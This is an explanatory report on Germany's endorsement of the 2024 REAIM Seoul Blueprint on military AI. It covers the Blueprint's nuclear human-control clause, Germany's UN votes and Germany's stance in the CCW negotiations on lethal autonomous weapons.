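# Germany's endorsement of the 2024 Seoul Blueprint for Action on military AI

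## What did Germany endorse in Seoul?

The Blueprint for Action is a document on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces. Germany and 60 other states endorsed it on 10 September 2024, at the close of a two-day summit in Seoul. Endorsement is a political declaration of support that creates no legal duty and needs no ratification. The Blueprint's 20 paragraphs deal with military AI in general, including weapons, software that helps commanders plan, cyber operations and information operations.

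The summit was part of a series called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. According to *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, the two countries wanted a broader debate than the one governments were already having about autonomous weapons.

That older debate takes place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. It concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is a working description, as governments had still not agreed on a definition by the end of 2024. Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, written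 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that most governments supported similar wording, but they disagreed about how to describe the human role in targeting and whether to include the word "lethal".

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, comes up constantly in both debates. It binds Germany regardless of any REAIM document and, among other things, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants.

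### From The Hague to Seoul

The first REAIM summit was held in The Hague in February 2023. Government representatives there agreed on the *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), a joint call for the responsible development, deployment and use of military AI. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 supporters, including Germany, the United States and China.

The Seoul summit followed on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Representatives of more than 90 states attended the ministerial roundtable on the second day, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, 38 of them at ministerial level, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI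 military use* (2024), a reprint of a Korea Herald article. The summit adopted the Blueprint at its closing session with the support of 61 states.

DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported on the day that some 30 governments represented at the summit did not back the Blueprint. China, the most prominent of them, took part in the ministerial dialogue but withheld support, although it had backed the Call to Action the year before. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* discussed the split in the context of the rivalry between the United States and China. India and Israel also attended but did not endorse the Blueprint. The hosts did not invite Russia because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Palayer and Bruun count 63 endorsers, which suggests that two more states joined after the summit.

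Officials in Seoul described the new text as more "action-oriented" than its predecessor, according to Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The two founders of the series then took the subject to the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted their resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against and five abstentions. Palayer and Bruun think the resolution keeps much of the Blueprint's spirit, but it does not mention weapons of mass destruction. Far more states voted for the resolution, which invites them to keep talking, than had endorsed the Seoul text three months earlier.

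### The evidence for Germany's endorsement

The Korean ministry announced the number of endorsers without naming them. It did give the Korean press nine examples, including France, Japan, Pakistan and the United States, but Germany was not among them. The main evidence that Germany endorsed the Blueprint is therefore Germany's own statement that it did.

Germany (2025) stated explicitly that it had endorsed the outcome documents of both summits, naming the Call to Action and the Blueprint. The statement appears in a submission of 11 April 2025 to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting views on military AI under resolution 79/239. A government's written statement to the UN about its own political act is good evidence, since Germany had little to gain from a false claim and the Korean hosts could have contradicted it at once.

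Germany was probably one of the original 61 endorsers rather than a later one. The submission gives no date for the endorsement, but Forces News' *China opts out as 60 countries agree on the responsible military use* named Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and France among the states that backed the document in Seoul.

Chapter II.1 of the German government's annual arms control report for 2024 (Bundestag printed paper 21/115), on new technologies and their military applications, does not mention Seoul. It covers a workshop in Frankfurt in May, a conference in Berlin in June on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and a meeting in Nuremberg in November on research and export control. The Foreign Office hosted, financed or took part in all three, which may be why the chapter includes them and not Seoul. The chapter does set out the policy behind the endorsement. The government advocates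 the responsible military use of AI and a ban on autonomous weapons that are beyond human control and cannot comply with international law.

Neither the two German documents nor the Korean ministry's account identifies Germany's representative in Seoul or quotes a German statement from the roundtable. Germany's reasons therefore have to be inferred from the submission it wrote seven months later. There, Germany called it indispensable for states to be able to use the technology's opportunities, insisted that technological progress must not suffer, and described combining this aim with responsible use as a "balancing act". It also praised REAIM for bringing together different regions and for including industry, researchers and civil society.

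The Blueprint is one of several overlapping political texts that Germany has endorsed. The others in the submission are NATO's 2021 Principles of Responsible Use, the US-led 2023 Political Declaration on military AI (endorsed by 58 states by the end of 2024), and the February 2025 Paris Declaration on human control in AI-enabled weapon systems. The Seoul text contained few new ideas for Germany, but it added a wider group of states, including Pakistan and Kenya as well as the NATO allies.

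### The three parts of the text

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has three parts, covering the impact of AI on international peace and security (paragraphs 1 to 6), the implementation of responsible AI (7 to 12) and future governance (13 to 20). In the last sentence of the short preamble, the endorsers "invite all stakeholders", including companies, universities and civil society groups as well as states, to do what the 20 paragraphs describe. Even the firmest verbs in those paragraphs are therefore grammatically part of an invitation.

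The first part sets benefits beside risks. Endorsers recognise that AI may improve precision and awareness of the situation on the ground, and so help to protect civilians. They also recognise that design flaws, biased data or misuse could cause harm, and that military AI could feed an arms race or lower the threshold for conflict. Paragraph 4 is a list of five uses that could deserve "particular policy attention":

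- weapons that use AI
- software that helps commanders make decisions in combat
- cyber operations
- electronic warfare
- information operations

This list goes further beyond the Geneva talks than any other part of the Blueprint. Software that proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon under the usual description, because an officer still orders the strike, but it may have a large influence on who dies. Palayer and Bruun note that reports from Gaza and Ukraine had made such uses a pressing matter for governments by 2024. Endorsers agree only that the five listed uses could need attention, and the paragraph sets no rules for them. Paragraph 5 concerns weapons of mass destruction and includes a clause on human control over nuclear weapons decisions. Paragraph 6 is about keeping harmful military AI away from irresponsible actors without cutting anyone off from civilian AI.

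Most of the Blueprint's substance is in its second part. In paragraph 7, endorsers affirm that AI applications must comply with international law, including, where applicable, the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law. The word "must" is strong because the duty already exists. The paragraph adds a public acknowledgement that a state cannot treat AI as a new field outside existing law. In paragraph 8, endorsers stress the importance of national strategies, standards and, "as appropriate", legislation.

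Paragraph 9 has the principles, in six points that are expressly not exhaustive. In shortened form they are:

- (a) AI applications should be ethical and human-centric.
- (b) Their use must comply with national and international law.
- (c) Humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of AI, and can never transfer that responsibility to machines.
- (d) Safeguards need to reduce the risk of malfunctions and unintended consequences, including those from bias.
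- (e) Appropriate human involvement needs to continue through development, deployment and use, with appropriate measures on human judgement and control over the use of force.
- (f) The relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what the systems produce.

Point (c) has the most categorical wording in the document. It establishes who is answerable for an attack, but not how much the machine may do beforehand. If an officer launches a weapon that searches an area and picks its own target, (c) does not forbid the launch, but the officer and the chain of command stay answerable for the result and cannot blame the algorithm.

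Any limit on the machine's role has to come from (e), which is much softer. It uses "appropriate" twice in one sentence, without setting a minimum or giving an example. A government could call it appropriate for a person to approve every strike, or for a person only to set the area, time window and type of target and then let the weapon operate on its own. This vagueness probably helped states with quite different views endorse the same sentence.

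Palayer and Bruun report that at the 2024 Geneva talks, Pakistan argued that weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace would breach international humanitarian law, and the United States disagreed. Both could likewise endorse the Blueprint because (f) uses "should", applies to personnel, and contains no legal conclusion about the weapon.

The remaining paragraphs of the second part deal with practice. Paragraph 10 lists the tools that engineers and ministries would use: rigorous testing and evaluation, validation, national oversight, continuous monitoring, training and clear accountability frameworks. Paragraph 11 encourages effective procedures for legal review, in which a state checks that its forces could use a new weapon lawfully. It also encourages confidence-building measures and the exchange of good practice among states. Paragraph 12 reassures defence ministries and industry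 that work on responsible AI can go on in parallel with research, development and experimentation without hampering them. Germany's later submission makes the same point in nearly the same words.

The third part, on future discussions, covers a common understanding of the technology, openness to states at different stages of adoption, help for developing countries, and data governance. Paragraph 19 acknowledges other initiatives, including the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where CCW states discuss LAWS. REAIM is to complement that work "without prejudice to ongoing discussions", so a state neither gives up nor advances a position in Geneva by endorsing the Blueprint.

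### How much the verbs demand

Each paragraph opens with a verb, and diplomats choose these with care. Sorted by strength, the 20 openings look like this:

| Opening verb | Paragraphs | What the endorser does |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize, acknowledge, note | 2, 3, 4, 9, 13, 17, 18, 19 | Accepts that something is the case |
| Stress, emphasize, underscore | 5, 6, 8, 12, 14, 15 | Declares something important |
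| Affirm | 1, 7 | Confirms a principle |
| Encourage | 11 | Favours a practice |
| Commit | 10, 16, 20 | Promises to do something |

Only three paragraphs open with a promise, and each promise is modest. In paragraph 16, endorsers commit to stronger cooperation on capacity-building to narrow the gap in knowledge between states. In paragraph 20, they commit to continuing dialogue. Paragraph 10 has a long list of testing and oversight tools, but it opens by committing endorsers to "engaging in further discussions" and to promoting dialogue on developing such measures. A state could keep that promise by attending the next meeting and discussing testing protocols, without testing anything.

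In paragraph 9, the endorsing states "acknowledge" six principles. A government that has publicly acknowledged that responsibility never passes to machines will find it awkward to argue the opposite later. But the penalty for breaking with that principle is embarrassment, and there is no procedure for establishing a breach.

The Blueprint lacks several things one would look for in an arms control agreement. It prohibits no weapon or practice, sets no deadlines, and does not require endorsers to report on what they have done. It also does not provide for anyone to check on the endorsing states. The word "verification" occurs twice, once for AI as an aid to monitoring arms control treaties and once for the technical checking of software. The preamble notes that risks need to be "identified, assessed and addressed", but no paragraph specifies an assessment, although DW reported that the document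 examines which risk assessments must be made.

RSIS argued in January 2025 that the Blueprint was a step forward from the Call to Action but would not advance the governance of military AI unless countries committed resources to carrying it out. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) defended the slow pace. He called the Blueprint an incremental step and warned, in remarks carried by Forces News, that many countries would refuse to engage if the process went too fast. The two judgements are compatible, because a text that demands so little can attract 61 governments but has very little influence on what they do next. The third summit was a rough test of Persi Paoli's warning, because its organisers asked for more.

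### A Coruña, February 2026

Germany's submission had referred to a summit planned for Spain in September 2025, which eventually took place in A Coruña in early February 2026. The outcome document, Pathways to Action, has 28 paragraphs. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report, lists Germany among the countries that endorsed it on the day. Only 35 of the 85 countries present did so. By July 2026, the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) had grown to 45 names, including Germany's. The United States and China were still absent, as were Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO allies of Germany that had all supported the Call to Action in 2023.

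The REAIM text from A Coruña builds on the Blueprint and uses firmer verbs, but drops the nuclear clause. In Seoul the endorsers encouraged the development of legal review procedures; the new wording is "conduct legal reviews", in line with each state's existing obligations. The text also recommends audit trails, incident reporting, training before operational use and a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. It names the factors that determine what human involvement is appropriate, including the operational context, the system's function, and its operators' training and fatigue. But the overall approach has not changed. The endorsers "invite all stakeholders" to take these steps, information-sharing is voluntary and subject to national security, and there is still no prohibition.

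Waldersee's Reuters report contains no official US explanation for staying out. Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which states want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries move fast. These accounts concern hesitant states in general, and none explains why the US stayed out after endorsing the first two documents in the series. Waldersee also says China endorsed neither earlier summit text, but the Dutch government lists it among the endorsers for 2023.

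A country absent from the Spanish list is not necessarily hostile to the basic idea. In November 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). The principle as he described it is about as general as paragraph 9(e) of the Blueprint, which the United States had endorsed in Seoul and China had not.

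## What does the nuclear clause mean for a country without nuclear weapons?

Germany has no nuclear weapons and has renounced them by treaty, but in Seoul it endorsed a clause about how governments decide to use them. At the end of paragraph 5 of the REAIM Blueprint, endorsers call it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Earlier in the paragraph, they say they want to keep AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, and want it to support disarmament.

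In the nuclear clause, endorsers "stress" human control over nuclear weapons but do not promise it. The clause does not use the word "solely", and software may contribute as long as humans stay involved and in control. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024) therefore overstated the Blueprint when it summarised it on the day as a promise to keep nuclear weapons solely in human control.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

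"Employment" means use in war, so the clause does not reach the design, storage or maintenance of the weapons.

"Informing" is the widest term, and paragraph 5 does not define it. In ordinary English it covers whatever shapes a leader's view before the decision, including early warning from satellites and radar, analysis of an adversary's military activity, and advice on how to respond. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, gave an example of such advice. He described leaders with little time choosing from a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms.

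"Executing" a decision covers authenticating the order, passing it on, preparing the weapon, and launching or dropping it.

The word "critical" narrows both terms, but the clause has no test for it. A weather forecast for the flight route informs a decision, though few people would call it critical. A government that wanted to automate part of the process could argue that the part was not critical.

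"Sovereign" most naturally means that each state makes these decisions for itself, so endorsers can say that humans should be in control without claiming a say in another country's nuclear decisions. The last phrase, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", allows a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons to endorse a rule about their use without accepting that they are legitimate or permanent.

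### Software that classifies a missile warning

Suppose a satellite detects a bright heat source over an adversary's territory. Software compares the signal with stored patterns and labels it a missile launch, a wildfire or reflected sunlight. A duty officer sees the label, checks with other stations and sends an assessment up the chain of command. A few minutes later it reaches a president, who decides whether to retaliate.

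The Blueprint's wording covers actions "critical to informing" the decision as well as the final decision itself. The classification is almost certainly one of those actions, because everything that follows depends on the label, so a human has to be involved and in control at that stage too. If the rule covered only the final decision, the software could do all the classifying unaided.

How much human involvement is enough remains an open question. An officer who sees the raw signal and can overrule the software's label clearly has some control. If the software discards signals it labels harmless without alerting the officer, the officer controls only the signals that remain. If the label goes straight into the president's briefing, there seems to be no human control over that step.

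The check matters because real attacks are rare. If the software examined 10,000 harmless heat sources a year and misidentified one in a thousand as a missile, it would raise ten false alarms a year. In September 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false.

An officer's presence does not guarantee independent judgement. Kimball warns of "automation bias", the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own assessment. He considers a human "in the loop" necessary but insufficient, and also wants early-warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and AI kept out of nuclear target selection. The Blueprint contains neither safeguard.

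### Where the wording came from

The United States, the United Kingdom and France wrote the key phrase two years before Seoul, in a joint working paper they submitted in August 2022 to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty allows five states to possess nuclear weapons, and all other parties forgo them. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the paper contained the same words about human control as the Blueprint, from "maintain" to "employment".

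In 2022, three nuclear powers wrote "we will maintain", a commitment about their own forces. In Seoul, 61 governments, most of them without nuclear weapons, agreed that maintaining control is crucial, but the new sentence omits "we will" and no longer specifies who has to maintain it.

Kimball notes that the original 2023 draft of the US-led Political Declaration on military AI included the nuclear clause, with "should" in place of "will", but that the current version does not. Germany endorsed both texts, so the Blueprint added a nuclear commitment that the declaration lacks.

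Other pledges cover different stages of the process:

| Pledge | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Executing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Blueprint, September 2024 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | No | Implied | Yes |
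| India, February 2026 | No | Yes | No |

The US posture review, a public statement of nuclear policy, is close to the Blueprint but more concrete. It refers to decisions "by the President" and covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. It also promises a human "in the loop". In 2012 the Pentagon used that term, for weapons in general, to describe systems that need a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. The Trump administration repeated the pledge in May 2026, in its national report for the next NPT review conference.

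On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed only "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement does not cover warning, analysis or the execution of orders, so the software in the example could classify missiles without human supervision and still be consistent with it.

China joined that statement two months after it declined the Blueprint. Its refusal in Seoul is therefore poor evidence that it rejects human control over nuclear use. It may have preferred the statement's narrower wording, or it may have objected to any of the Blueprint's 19 other paragraphs. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association calls the overall consensus "broad but loose". It finds no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how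 to put the principle into practice.

### German crews and American bombs

Germany takes part in nuclear planning through NATO. Under the alliance's nuclear sharing arrangement, the United States keeps B61 bombs at Büchel, an air base in western Germany, for German aircraft to carry in a war. Neither government confirms the number, but independent estimates put it at roughly 10 to 20. American personnel guard the bombs and control the codes that unlock them. The German air force has long assigned Tornado jets to carry the bombs. In 2022 Germany chose the American F-35A to replace the Tornado in this role and ordered 35 of them. Under the original plan, the first would arrive at Büchel in 2027.

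Germany cannot authorise the use of these bombs. NATO's procedure requires political approval by its Nuclear Planning Group, where Germany has a seat, and authorisation by the US president. The German government can, however, refuse to send its aircraft and crews.

If the president gave the order and Germany took part, German personnel would carry out much of the strike. They would relay the order to the base, prepare the aircraft, fly it to the target and release the bomb. The strike could not happen without those steps, so they are "critical" on any sensible reading. It is less clear whether escort and refuelling flights by other German aircraft are critical, since another ally might provide them.

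Germany could also help inform the decision. NATO and Washington might draw partly on German radar data or intelligence, and a German minister would give advice in the Nuclear Planning Group. Advisers in Berlin would brief the chancellor on whether to let the aircraft take off.

All of this applies the clause to a case it does not mention. The wording covers "all actions" of a certain kind, with no limit to actions by the owner of the weapon. Nuclear sharing, allies and host countries do not appear. Two readings are possible:

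- **Narrow:** The phrase began as a pledge by three nuclear powers about their own arsenals, and "sovereign decisions" are the decisions of states that own the weapons. Germany merely supports a principle for others to follow.
- **Broad:** The clause attaches to actions, whoever performs them. A German pilot who drops an American bomb is executing an American decision, so Germany has to keep that step under human control.

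The broad reading fits the words better. One could plausibly extend it to treat Germany's choice to take part as itself a sovereign decision "concerning" nuclear use, so that the clause would also cover the briefing of the chancellor. Neither the wording nor its history settles whether that extension is correct.

Germany easily meets the "executing" half for now because the Tornado and the F-35A both have a human pilot. The "informing" half is harder to judge because the F-35A's computers merge data from several sensors into one picture for the pilot, and it also flies conventional missions. Kimball warns that under US plans to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems, a misconfiguration in software meant mainly for conventional operations could contribute to accidental nuclear use. He was not writing about Büchel, but an aircraft with both roles raises a similar question about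 which software needs the stricter rule.

### What Germany has done since Seoul

Germany did not raise human control over nuclear use in two UN statements in October 2025, though both were obvious occasions to do so. Its *Statement First Committee of the 80th UN General Assembly* (2025), delivered on 17 October, covered nuclear weapons and the upcoming 2026 NPT review conference. The delegation wanted measures to reduce nuclear risk "at the center" of that conference, alongside transparency and verification, and defended NATO's deterrence posture as defensive, proportionate and lawful. It did not mention AI, although human control over nuclear use would have been an easy example of risk reduction. Ten days later, Germany's *Thematic Discussion on Other Disarmament Measures* (2025) dealt only with cybersecurity.

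The 2026 NPT conference gave Germany little to build on. Kimball reports that it was the third in a row to end without a consensus outcome.

The United Nations voting record shows that Germany abstained on 31 October 2025 from a vote on a Mexican draft resolution about AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the draft as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of using AI in these systems.

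The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is stronger than the Blueprint. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of the command systems as a whole, not just of critical actions. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. A government could consistently support the Seoul clause and think the Assembly's text went too far.

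The committee held no separate vote on the demand for human control, so Germany never rejected that demand specifically. It abstained on the two paragraphs that the committee did vote on separately. One was about technical weaknesses of AI, such as malfunctions and misleading outputs, that could lead to accidental nuclear use. The other only put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

Germany's abstention looks more like a common NATO position than a specifically German objection. The United States, the United Kingdom and France, which had written the Seoul wording, voted against the draft, together with Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina and Burundi. The other 29 NATO members all abstained, while the four EU members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) voted in favour. However, Belgium, which also takes part in nuclear sharing, voted with Canada to put the subject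 on the next agenda, and Germany could have done the same.

Germany's own reasons are not established. It did not speak on the draft at the committee's meeting of 3 November, where other delegations explained their votes. The transcript, United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), shows what the objections were:

- Japan, which also relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI.
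- India abstained although its policy is that humans take decisions on nuclear use. It thought AI might improve nuclear command systems and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology.
- Switzerland voted for the draft but abstained on the paragraph about technical weaknesses, which in its view mixed general digital risks with those specific to AI.

Any of these arguments could have appealed to Berlin, but attributing one to Germany would be a guess.

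The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Germany is not among the nine opponents named in a United Nations press release, and it probably abstained again. Between the two votes, it co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI in general, which the committee adopted on 6 November. Germany was evidently willing to promote the broader subject at the UN, but it passed up a chance to vote for a principle on nuclear weapons that it had called especially crucial a year earlier.

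### The missing clause of 2026

The Pathways to Action, the newer REAIM text that Germany also endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons. Its closest substitute for the Seoul nuclear clause is paragraph 12, which says that AI systems that assist decisions "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Taken literally, that would also cover the missile-warning software. But the paragraph then makes the degree of human involvement depend on what is "appropriate" in the circumstances, a qualification that the Seoul clause did not have.

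The omission does not cancel what Germany endorsed in Seoul, because endorsers of the new text want to put the earlier documents' principles into practice. But none of the new text's recommendations is about applying human control to nuclear decisions.

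## What has Germany argued for on autonomous weapons in Geneva?

In Geneva, Germany has long argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and for rules on other weapons with autonomous functions. Its view of what legal form these measures should take has changed more. In 2017 it proposed a political declaration, and by autumn 2026 it was backing a binding treaty. During the CCW review conference that November, however, it signalled that it would accept less than a binding treaty.

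### Why one country can stop the CCW

The CCW is a 1980 framework convention. The main treaty has general provisions, and separate protocols contain the rules for particular kinds of weapon. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, counts five protocols, including one on blinding lasers. A binding agreement on LAWS would most likely become the sixth.

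Consensus means that a decision passes only if no party objects, which gives every party an effective veto, though not a formal one. The rule covers procedure as well as substance, so one government can hold up a conference by refusing to accept its agenda. The parties last banned a type of weapon in 1995, when they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers.

Under such a rule, diplomats often choose wording that postpones the disagreement. In 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct, so both governments that wanted a ban and those that wanted no new law could agree to the task.

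The GGE had to report to the review conference at the end of 2026, and the parties hoped it would finish a year early. This was the group's first three-year mandate, according to remarks by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. He led 30 days of formal meetings.

### The rolling text and its two tiers

From 2024 the group worked on the rolling text, a draft that the chair revised after each round of comments. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stays close to the usual description of LAWS but clarifies its scope. A system still counts as LAWS if a human sets the target parameters beforehand, or if its users aim it only at objects.

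A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. If an officer launches one with instructions to attack any tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour, the officer has chosen the place, the time and the type of target. The drone still selects which tank to strike, so it is a LAWS under the December text.

In September 2026 the chair explained that the group understood its final wording to refer to what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended it for. The chair also distinguished a class of targets, such as "any tank", from a specific group that military personnel have identified, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, the drone in the valley is still a LAWS, but it might not be one if the officer had sent it against a particular column of tanks that scouts had located.

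Under the two-tier approach, states would prohibit some LAWS and regulate the rest. The main provisions of the December text are:

- **Prohibitions:** Nobody may use LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with international humanitarian law for some other reason. The same goes for LAWS whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Attacks on civilians with LAWS are also illegal.
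- **Requirements:** All other LAWS need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission without a human, and that somebody can deactivate it in time.

The prohibitions add little to existing law, because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful. Their value would be in getting 128 governments to agree in writing on how the law applies to these machines. The requirements go further, but most of the concrete ones are worded with "should". One of these is to restrict LAWS to "military objects". Read literally, that would rule out using them against people, including enemy soldiers.

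The drone attack in the valley could be legal or illegal, depending on what else is there. If the valley contains only enemy armour, the officer can foresee what the drone will hit. If farmers are driving heavy machinery there and the software sometimes mistakes it for a tank, the officer may be unable to anticipate and limit the effects, which would make the attack illegal.

### What the group agreed in September 2026

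The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several delegations pressed for cuts in the last week. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross had warned against weakening the draft, calling the draft's characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems "workable and principled" and urging states to keep the prohibitions (ICRC, 2026).

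The final text kept the characterisation but lost other parts. Brazil's delegation complained that the group had weakened the prohibitions and failed to recognise the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. It also objected to the lack of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, although the December version had not used those words either. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, blames mainly the United States and Russia. Rohrbach writes that they attacked wording that had seemed settled for years, and that the final text lost its reference to ethics and a requirement for humans to check AI-generated targets.

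Software updates also remained an unresolved issue. The December text asked states to review a LAWS again after any change that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. This was one of the more practical provisions, because an update can turn a lawful weapon into an unlawful one. French and American diplomats both later listed the issue among those that needed more work.

Governments disagreed on whether the report kept the two-tier approach. France and Spain said the report confirmed it, while Cuba regretted its absence. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting the following week, records these exchanges.

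Germany was among the more satisfied delegations. It called the outcome "an excellent result" given how far apart the parties had been, though it would have liked "certain additional elements", which it did not name.

### From a political declaration to a treaty

At the GGE's first session, in November 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration, which could be followed by a code of conduct. In the declaration, states would affirm that humans should continue to make the ultimate decisions on lethal force and keep sufficient control over the weapons they use. The proposal was a compromise between governments that wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons and military powers that saw no need for new rules.

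German coalition agreements had already gone further. In 2013 the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised to work for an *Ächtung* under international law of fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from humans. The 2018 and 2021 agreements repeated the aim but left out the words "under international law". *Ächtung* can mean a legal ban or a collective condemnation, so a government could propose a declaration in Geneva and still say it was keeping its coalition promise.

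The two-tier approach appeared in Germany's joint papers a few years later. In July 2022 Germany and six other European states proposed outlawing LAWS that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the others. In a working paper for the 2024 meeting of CCW parties, Germany (2024) promised to keep working towards "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" and towards regulation of weapons with autonomous functions. It called human control "paramount" at every stage from development to use and considered the CCW "uniquely suited" to the task, but did not mention a treaty in the paper.

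Germany's proposed ban covers weapons that operate without human control, whereas the first tier of the rolling text covers weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The drone in the valley is not fully autonomous in Germany's sense, because an officer decides where, when and against what it operates, so Germany would regulate it rather than ban it. The rolling text would prohibit its use only where the officer could not foresee the effects.

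In 2025 Germany and ten other European states submitted a paper, included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, on the "human element", meaning the human role in decisions to use force. More importantly, Brazil spoke that September on behalf of 39 parties, including Germany, and three observer states. Its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) declared the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations", described the group as "ready to move ahead" and praised the two-tier approach. Two months later Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper to the annual meeting of parties on behalf of 44 states, again including Germany.

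Germany joined the call for negotiations four months after a new coalition government took office, despite a change of emphasis in its security policy. The coalition agreement of May 2025 put defence and credible deterrence through NATO at the centre of that policy, according to *Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025*, the federal government's annual arms control report.

Rohrbach writes that Germany has supported binding regulation since the debate began. That claim fits the 2013 coalition agreement better than the 2017 proposal. German diplomats were proposing prohibitions by 2022, supported negotiations from September 2025 and were calling for a binding treaty by the autumn of 2026. The September 2025 statement still left the legal form open, referring only to "an instrument".

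### Germany's votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has also discussed LAWS since 2023, in parallel with the CCW. It decides by majority, so no single state can block it, but its resolutions are not binding. Germany voted for the Assembly's first resolution on LAWS in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. It also supported the next one, which passed a year later by 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions.

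Germany saw these votes as compatible with the work in Geneva. In its 2024 paper, it thanked Austria, the main sponsor, for stressing the central role of the GGE, and hoped that meetings in New York would "complement" the group's work.

On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for another LAWS resolution (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Germany was very probably one of them, given its earlier votes and what it was asking for in Geneva that month.

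### Before the review conference

The GGE's mandate ended in 2026, and the review conference had to decide what came next. At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate. Austria warned that another round of discussion would not settle anything. Panama doubted whether the group was worth keeping without such a mandate and suggested limiting it to five days of meetings if it continued as before.

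Germany was more cautious. It wanted to deepen work on "a meaningful instrument" and called the CCW "the right place" for it, but did not ask for negotiations or a treaty. France, its partner from 2017, was open to negotiations but also willing to seek a mandate everyone could accept.

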